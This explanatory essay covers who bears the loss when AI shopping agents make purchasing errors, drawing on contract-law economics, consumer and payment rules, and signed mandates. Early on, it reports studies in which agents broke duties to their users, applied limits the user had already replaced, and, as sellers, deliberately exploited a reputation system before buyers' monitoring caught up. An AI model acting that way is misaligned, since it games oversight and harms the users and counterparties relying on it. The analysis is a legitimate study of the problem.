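Newer models do better on some measures. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that failures to follow shopping instructions fell with each generation and were close to zero for the latest models at the time. But Liu tested 17 openly available models from 2025 and 2026 and found that 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the user, such as keeping a confidence or getting approval. When a user tightened a limit halfway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.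 An agent that makes this error could carry out a mistaken instruction after the user has corrected it. Liu's benchmark did not include the strongest commercial models.

No published test seems to have measured whether AI agents point out a counterparty's error or exploit it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) comes close, since it trains agents to decide what to disclose on a user's behalf, but it leaves out cases in which the law requires disclosure and calls for a separate test of them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that AI sellers took advantage of weaknesses in a market's reputation system without being told to. In about 43% of tests, they showed an intention to exploit the early rounds, before buyers' monitoring had caught up. This is a reason to worry that agents would also exploit pricing errors, although gaming a reputation system differs from accepting a wrong price.

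The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give an agent the same shopping task with the laptop priced at $1,200, $840, $300 and $12, and vary whether a promotion explains the price. They could count how often the agent buys, asks, warns or orders extra laptops to resell. Including genuine sales would show whether an agent that catches pricing errors also needlessly questions its user about ordinary discounts.

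### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that if a user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards asking before any potentially costly action. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) is more general. It says the model should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should raise concerns about a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the user's final decision. Under either set of rules, the agent should ask the café owner about the two tonnes of flour.

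OpenAI's 2025 rules tell the model to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and to agree in advance on what it may spend. They also warn that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything. Anthropic's constitution says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. On long tasks, it encourages the model to look for ways to ask questions while continuing other work.

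The two differ more on third parties. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should limit disruption to non-users as well as users, but must not act as an enforcer of morality or contact people on its own initiative. An agent following these rules could ask a shop about a price as part of a purchase, but probably should not report errors to shops where its user is buying nothing. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should not deceive or harm others on a user's behalf. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic's constitution therefore comes closer than OpenAI's rules to ruling out ordering the $12 laptop without asking the shop about the price.

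OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's revised rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attention to the people an action affects and respect for professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A shop that has mispriced a laptop at $12 is clearly one of those affected, but the user may intend to get it at that price.

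In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in the 2025 version has the same problem: a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. A harder example would be a shop that often sells at a loss and has listed a $1,200 laptop at $300, with no promotion and no limit on quantity.

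## Who should bear the loss

Even a careful AI agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, and someone has to pay for it. A common answer in law and economics is to put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. If a shop could have prevented a $500 loss by spending $5, while the customer would have had to spend $50, the shop should bear the loss, because it will then have a reason to spend the $5.

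The test is harder to apply when one party can best prevent an error and another can best detect it. Only the seller can stop its staff from typing $12 instead of $1,200. Once the price is on the website, a customer who compares prices may notice the error before the seller does, as happened with the laser printers. If the seller bore the whole loss, it would take more care over its prices, but customers who noticed an error would profit by keeping quiet.

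### When care only protects money

In *Mutual and Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law*, Rasmusen and Ayres (1993) argue that the least-cost avoider test suits accidents better than mistaken contracts. If a careless driver breaks someone's leg, no court can reverse the injury. A pricing error mostly moves money from one party to the other, and a court can move it back by cancelling the sale. Preventing such an error may therefore cost more than it saves.

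One of their models concerns a seller who leaves a zero off a price. Suppose the seller means to charge $1,200, which is what the item is worth to the buyer, but charges $120. Cancelling the sale and reselling the item costs the seller $20. The table shows how much the seller ends up with under three rules.

| Rule | Buyer noticed the error | Buyer did not notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller can never cancel | $120 | $120 |
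| The seller can cancel only if both sides were mistaken | $120 | $1,180 |
| The seller can cancel whenever it was mistaken | $1,200 | $1,180 |

The $1,200 in the last row assumes that a buyer who cannot profit from an error will point it out, so no sale has to be cancelled. The seller does worst under the first rule, which leaves it with $120 either way. The middle rule oddly lets a buyer who noticed the error and stayed quiet keep the bargain, while a buyer who also missed the error loses it. American law avoids the worst of this problem by also releasing a party whose mistake the other side had reason to know about. Tuzet, in *Mistake in Contract*, reports a consensus among lawyers that a shared mistake makes a contract void or voidable. Rasmusen and Ayres find little economic reason to treat shared mistakes more leniently than one-sided ones, though they construct a special case in which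 the middle rule is best.

The rules also affect how much care the seller takes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of leaving off the zero. A seller who can never cancel stands to lose $1,080, so it would pay up to $10.80 for a check that prevents the error. A seller who can cancel stands to lose only $20 and would pay up to 20 cents. Any spending above 20 cents would only protect money that the buyer would otherwise have gained.

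Rasmusen and Ayres apply this reasoning to a builder that bid $780,305 for a piping contract in Los Angeles after leaving out a $301,769 item late at night. The builder found the error within hours, while the city could still turn to the next bidder, and the court released the builder from its bid. Holding builders to such bids would make them check their sums more often, but this would save little if cancelling costs little. Errors of judgement, such as underestimating the cost of labour, tend to surface later, when cancelling costs more.

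Their argument has limits. If both sides spend money before they discover the mistake, each loses only part of the total when the contract ends, so neither may take enough care. Enforcing every contract can also encourage sellers to cause buyers' mistakes. A shop that could enforce every order from a confused AI agent would have a reason to make its order page more confusing.

### Five hundred orders for $12 laptops

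Suppose a shop lists a $1,200 laptop at $12. The laptops cost the shop $1,000 each, and 500 buyers' AI agents order two apiece before the staff notice. If the shop filled the orders, it would lose $988 on each of 1,000 laptops, or $988,000. Each buyer has also spent $15 on a carrying case that fits nothing else, so cancelling the orders would waste $7,500.

The shop has a 1% chance of making this error in any year. It could prevent the error by having a second person check its prices, which would cost $200 a year. Whether it does so depends on how much the error would cost it.

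| Rule | Seller's loss | Buyers' loss | Most the seller would pay each year to prevent the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement | $988,000 | None | $9,880 |
| Free cancellation | None | $7,500 | Nothing |
| Cancellation with reliance loss | $7,500 | None | $75 |
| Equal division of the reliance loss | $3,750 | $3,750 | $37.50 |

The $200 check looks worthwhile when the contract is enforced. If the shop can cancel, the error wastes only $75 a year on average, so the check costs more than it saves. It would then be worth buying only if the chance of an error were above about 2.7% a year.

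Enforcement also wastes part of the $988,000 instead of transferring all of it to the buyers. Suppose each buyer values a second laptop at only $700. The shop would give up 500 machines that cost it $1,000 each to people who value them at $300 less, which wastes $150,000. The buyers could reduce that waste by reselling the laptops, but cancelling the orders avoids it altogether.

Free cancellation has the opposite fault, because the shop would not spend even $50 a year on a check that saves its customers $75. It might also be tempted to advertise impossible prices and cancel the orders. If the shop could cancel but had to compensate buyers for their reliance loss, it would pay for a $50 check and decline a $200 one, which is the right decision in both cases. This is the German rule, except that German law would probably give nothing to a buyer whose agent ordered a laptop at $12, because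 she ought to have known of the mistake. Compensation would matter more if the shop had mistakenly listed the laptop at $840, a less obvious mistake.

Apportionment, which divides the loss according to fault, works badly here, though it seems fair. Dividing the $7,500 loss equally gives the shop too little reason to buy a $50 check. A more exact division would require someone to examine what 500 agents knew, which would cost $50,000 at $100 per buyer. Dividing the $988,000 equally would be even stranger, because each buyer would pay $506 for a laptop, a price nobody offered. Apportionment makes more sense for losses as large as the one in the J-Com case, where the exchange paid about a quarter of the broker's loss.

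The buyers could also check, but 500 checks would cost less than the shop's $200 only if each cost less than 40 cents. The few minutes a person would spend looking up prices are probably worth more than that. An AI agent that already compares prices might flag the error for a cent, or $5 for all 500 buyers, which is well worth paying to save $75. So only the shop can prevent this error, but the buyers' agents can detect it most cheaply.

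If the first agent to notice a wrong price told the shop, most of the other orders might never happen. The agent's user would gain nothing from the warning, so the shop could offer a $50 voucher to the first person who reports the error. The shop could also pay innocent buyers' small losses automatically, since nobody will sue over a $15 case.

### When the shop did nothing wrong

The loss is harder to assign when the user's own AI agent made the mistake and the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user gave the agent some authority, and the account, card and order were genuine, but the user did not want the result.

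Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an AI agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's AI agent. Wagman argues that existing dispute procedures do not clearly establish who should pay for this kind of failure.

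The three errors should probably be treated differently. If the user gave the dates, the provider could easily have prevented the first error by comparing dates before payment, so it should bear the cost of the flights. If the user asked only for "a beach holiday", the hotel is a reasonable reading of a vague request, and the user should bear that loss. Who should pay for the missing bags depends on what the agent knew. If it had a record of the family checking four bags on every trip, it should have asked before giving them up.

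The provider has an advantage like the shop's in the laptop example, because one improvement to its software helps every user. A date check that cost $100,000 to build would cost 10 cents per user if spread over a million users, much less than the value of the time each would spend rereading every booking. But if the provider paid for every unwanted purchase, users would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some would claim to have wanted something else whenever they regretted an order. The provider could limit this by paying only when an order breaks a recorded instruction, or by leaving the first $25 of each loss with the user.

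FBT Gibbons expects control to be one of the main factors in deciding who pays. The provider sets the default spending limits, decides when the agent must ask for approval, and turns a broad request into a particular order. A provider that lets its agent buy without asking below some threshold is therefore deciding who bears certain losses, even if its designers think of the threshold as a convenience.

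### Claims against the provider

The provider's terms may limit how much the user can recover. If they cap liability at a year's subscription and the user pays $20 a month, the family could recover at most $240 for its flights. An American court might refuse to apply an extreme disclaimer, but courts often upheld the telegraph companies' limits, and a $240 cap is less extreme than a refund of the price of one telegram.

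British consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service must use reasonable care and skill. It cannot exclude that duty or limit its liability below the price the consumer paid, and a court can strike down a higher limit as unfair. A user would still have to show that the provider was careless, and a booking for the wrong weekend does not prove that by itself. If the AI agent counts as digital content instead of a service, the Act requires it to be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and a breach of that requirement may be easier for the user to prove.

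The European Union's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers both digital content and digital services, so the user need not decide which one she has. Either must match the contract's description and do what consumers can reasonably expect. If a fault appears while the provider is supplying a continuous service, such as a subscription, the provider must prove that the service met this standard. But the directive's own remedies are repair, a lower price or an end to the subscription. Each country's law of damages determines whether the provider must also pay for the flights.

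Product liability law is unlikely to help with an ordinary unwanted purchase. A new EU directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness for injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 and many American courts apply a similar limit. If an AI agent ordered the wrong cleaning chemical and the chemical ruined the user's floor, she might have a claim for the floor. If the agent ordered ten times too much of the right chemical, she would have to rely on her contract with the provider.

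### Claims against the shop and the bank

A British or European consumer often has a simpler remedy, because she can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She usually pays the return postage and must not have used the goods beyond inspecting them. So a Londoner whose agent bought a hundred mugs instead of one could send back 99, or all of them if the shop would not accept part of the order. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to have a withdrawal function on their websites, which an AI agent could use as easily as the order button.

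This right puts part of the loss on a shop that did nothing wrong, which has to process the return and may have to sell the goods at a discount. The shop can spread that cost across its prices, as it already does for customers who change their minds. The right does not cover flights, or hotel rooms for particular dates, so it would not help Wagman's family. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, although many shops accept returns voluntarily.

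Payment disputes offer another route, but their rules mostly concern thieves and bad sellers.

| | A thief used the card | The shop sent faulty goods | The AI agent bought something unwanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Credit card user loses $50 at most | Dispute the charge with the card issuer | No clear right to a refund |
| Britain | Usually loses £35 at most | Claim against the shop, and often the credit card issuer | Return most goods within 14 days |
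| European Union | Usually loses €50 at most | Claim against the shop, or dispute the card payment | Return most goods within 14 days |

The American rules that matter most are Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. FBT Gibbons points out that both were designed for payments that a consumer either authorised or did not. If a user enabled an AI agent but never approved a particular purchase, that purchase fits neither category well.

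Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one by somebody without actual authority, but it excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card or other means of access. Under the official commentary, if she gives a relative her card and he spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that he may no longer use it. A bank would argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent. It could also argue that if the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the transfer herself.

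Banks already seem to take this view. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says that banks treat purchases by an authorised AI system as the customer's responsibility. Painter has a commercial interest because he sells a product that addresses the problem, but his account is consistent with the commentary on Regulation E.

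In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. It does not help the user when the seller delivered what the agent ordered. The section also normally requires a direct link between card issuer and seller, which a platform might break by taking the user's money and paying the seller itself.

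A less familiar British and EU rule may fit better. A customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund of some card payments, even though she authorised them, if she had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The rule is usually applied to hotels and car-hire firms, which often add charges later. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy printer paper whenever it runs out, and the agent spends £180 instead of the usual £20. She could argue that she agreed to purchases but to no particular sum. The bank would answer that her agent accepted the exact price at the checkout. Even if she won, the rule covers only unexpectedly high charges, so it would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong paper at the expected price.

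Card companies could write better rules than these themselves. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (October 2026) describes a system from the same company that checks each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays. The protection gives the company a reason to catch errors, since it pays for them. JPMorgan Chase instead blocks AI agents from using credit cards that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Blocking avoids disputes but also stops purchases that customers want.

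### What a signed mandate proves

Many of these disputes will depend on records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells her AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order from her account, the provider has a record of her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three may be accurate, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the task she set.

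The retailer may have accepted an access token, a piece of data that lets software use an account without its password. The user could have approved that token weeks earlier for a different purpose. It still works at the checkout because her instruction not to buy anything is stored only on the provider's computers.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to supply better evidence. It uses signed mandates, which are digital records of what a user asked for and approved. A cryptographic signature lets other companies check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. If the shirt buyer had signed a "search only" mandate and the retailer's system had received it, the retailer could not easily claim that she had approved the purchase.

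But as Wagman argues, a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in her interest or had no outside incentive to favour a seller. It also cannot prove that she meant what she signed. If a café owner types 2,000 kilograms of flour instead of 20 and signs the result, the mandate accurately records an amount she did not intend.

Errors can also arise when the provider turns the user's words into limits that other companies' software can enforce. For the shirt, Fortune suggests limits such as a 15-minute search, no purchase, and no passing of buying power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. She could catch a bad translation at that point, but she would have one more screen to read, and a preference such as "something my father would wear" can't be translated into a limit at all.

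A mandate could matter more as information for the seller. If a shop's system receives an order for 100 mugs with a mandate for one, the shop has reason to know of the mistake. In England or the United States, that could release a user who would otherwise have to keep the mugs. But disclosing her limit can hurt her in a negotiation, as it hurt the AI buyers that revealed their budgets. A payment service could solve this by checking the order against the limit and telling the seller only whether it passes.

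The mandate would still be only part of the evidence. FBT Gibbons would also want to know which permissions were in force when the agent acted, why it chose this purchase over the alternatives, which terms the shop presented and to whom, and how the payment service approved the charge. Different companies hold these records, and the user may hold none. A provider that can blame the user for gaps in its logs has little reason to improve them. A court or card network could change that by presuming that the user's account is right when the provider can't produce its log.

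The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require certain AI agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's delegation. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require evidence connecting the user's request to the shop's and payment service's records.

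### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched its own payment system on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets AI agents pay without seeing the user's card details. At first, it is available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots.

A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves them with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to her real card.

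Approval prevents many errors, because a user who wanted one laptop will probably notice ten laptops and a total of $8,400. It also shifts more of the remaining risk to her, because if she approves the ten laptops anyway, OpenAI and the shop can both produce a record of her decision. The record is weaker evidence about anything the screen did not show. If the screen listed a flight and its price but not that the fare was non-refundable, she approved the flight without knowing she couldn't get a refund.

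ChatGPT Wallet does not create a new remedy for an approved purchase that turns out to be wrong. Users keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. They deal directly with the shops, which control returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). A user whose laptop arrives broken can dispute the charge. If the laptop works but is the wrong model, and the approval screen named that model, she depends on the shop's returns policy or any extra cover her card offers.

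Shops have spent years training their fraud filters to stop automated checkouts, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that those filters may still reject legitimate orders from AI agents. A rejected order usually does less harm than an unwanted one, but not if the user needed the last seat on a flight. Users should not cancel an alternative until the shop confirms the order.

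Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. These limits will catch large errors but miss small ones. A $500 limit on electronics would block an order for ten laptops but allow a $480 laptop with the wrong keyboard. Once users stop approving each order, the provider will make more of the decisions that lead to mistakes, and the case for making it pay for them will be stronger.

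### Liability rules set in advance

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example based on who can prevent each kind of harm most cheaply. The card industry did this when it introduced chips. A shop or bank that had not adopted them had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, so both had a strong reason to upgrade.

It is much harder to check whether an AI agent used good judgement than whether a shop has a chip reader, so an advance rule would work best for errors that a computer can verify. The provider could pay when an order breaks a recorded limit on spending, quantity or date. The seller could pay when it ignores a limit that its system received. The user could bear the loss when a purchase within her limits disappoints her. A provider might respond by recording as few limits as possible, so the rule would also need to require a minimum set, such as a budget and a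 quantity for every task.

The companies that could adopt such a rule also have little reason to agree on one. Wagman notes that private standards suit identity and payment data because everyone gains when systems work together, but each company would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms will still accept liability for their agents' errors, up to a cap, to win users' trust. If none does, legislators may have to write the default rule.

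The least-cost avoider test should also come after cancellation, for the reason Rasmusen and Ayres give. If the shop can take back an unopened laptop, the loss falls from $1,200 to perhaps $20 for postage and handling. The provider should pay the $20 if its agent misread a clear instruction. Making it pay $1,200 while the user keeps the laptop would encourage it to spend far too much to prevent an error that is cheap to reverse.

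### Insurance

Once a rule assigns a risk to someone, an insurer can price it. Suppose a policy covers a million users, and each year one in a thousand loses $200 to an agent's mistake. Claims would average $200,000 a year, or 20 cents per user. The insurer could also charge careful providers less, much as car insurers do with good drivers.

Insurance works when mistakes are mostly unrelated, but users of the same AI model are likely to suffer the same mistake at the same time. If a faulty update made 5% of one million agents repeat a $200 order on one day, the claims would come to $10 million, fifty times the yearly average. The insurer could cap its payout for any one event, but its customers would lose their cover when they most needed it. The insurer would do better to require spending limits and a way to stop all the agents at once, because those measures reduce the number of bad orders.

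### Arbitration

Arbitration lets the parties send a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. An arbitrator who understood the logs could decide quickly whether an agent had exceeded its instructions. If an agent ordered $90 of the wrong printer ink, a decision within a week on written evidence would be much more useful to the user than a right to sue.

The objection is that the provider usually writes the arbitration clause. It deals with the arbitration service repeatedly, while each user appears once, and private decisions set no precedent for later users. The clause may also bar users from bringing their claims together. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Few people will arbitrate individually over $30, so a provider could keep making the same small mistake at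 little risk.

British law treats a compulsory arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. A provider could avoid this objection by making arbitration optional for the user. It could also pay the fee itself and publish the decisions with names removed. Other users could then see how arbitrators treat mistakes such as an order for the wrong weekend, and the provider would have a list of the errors it most needs to fix.
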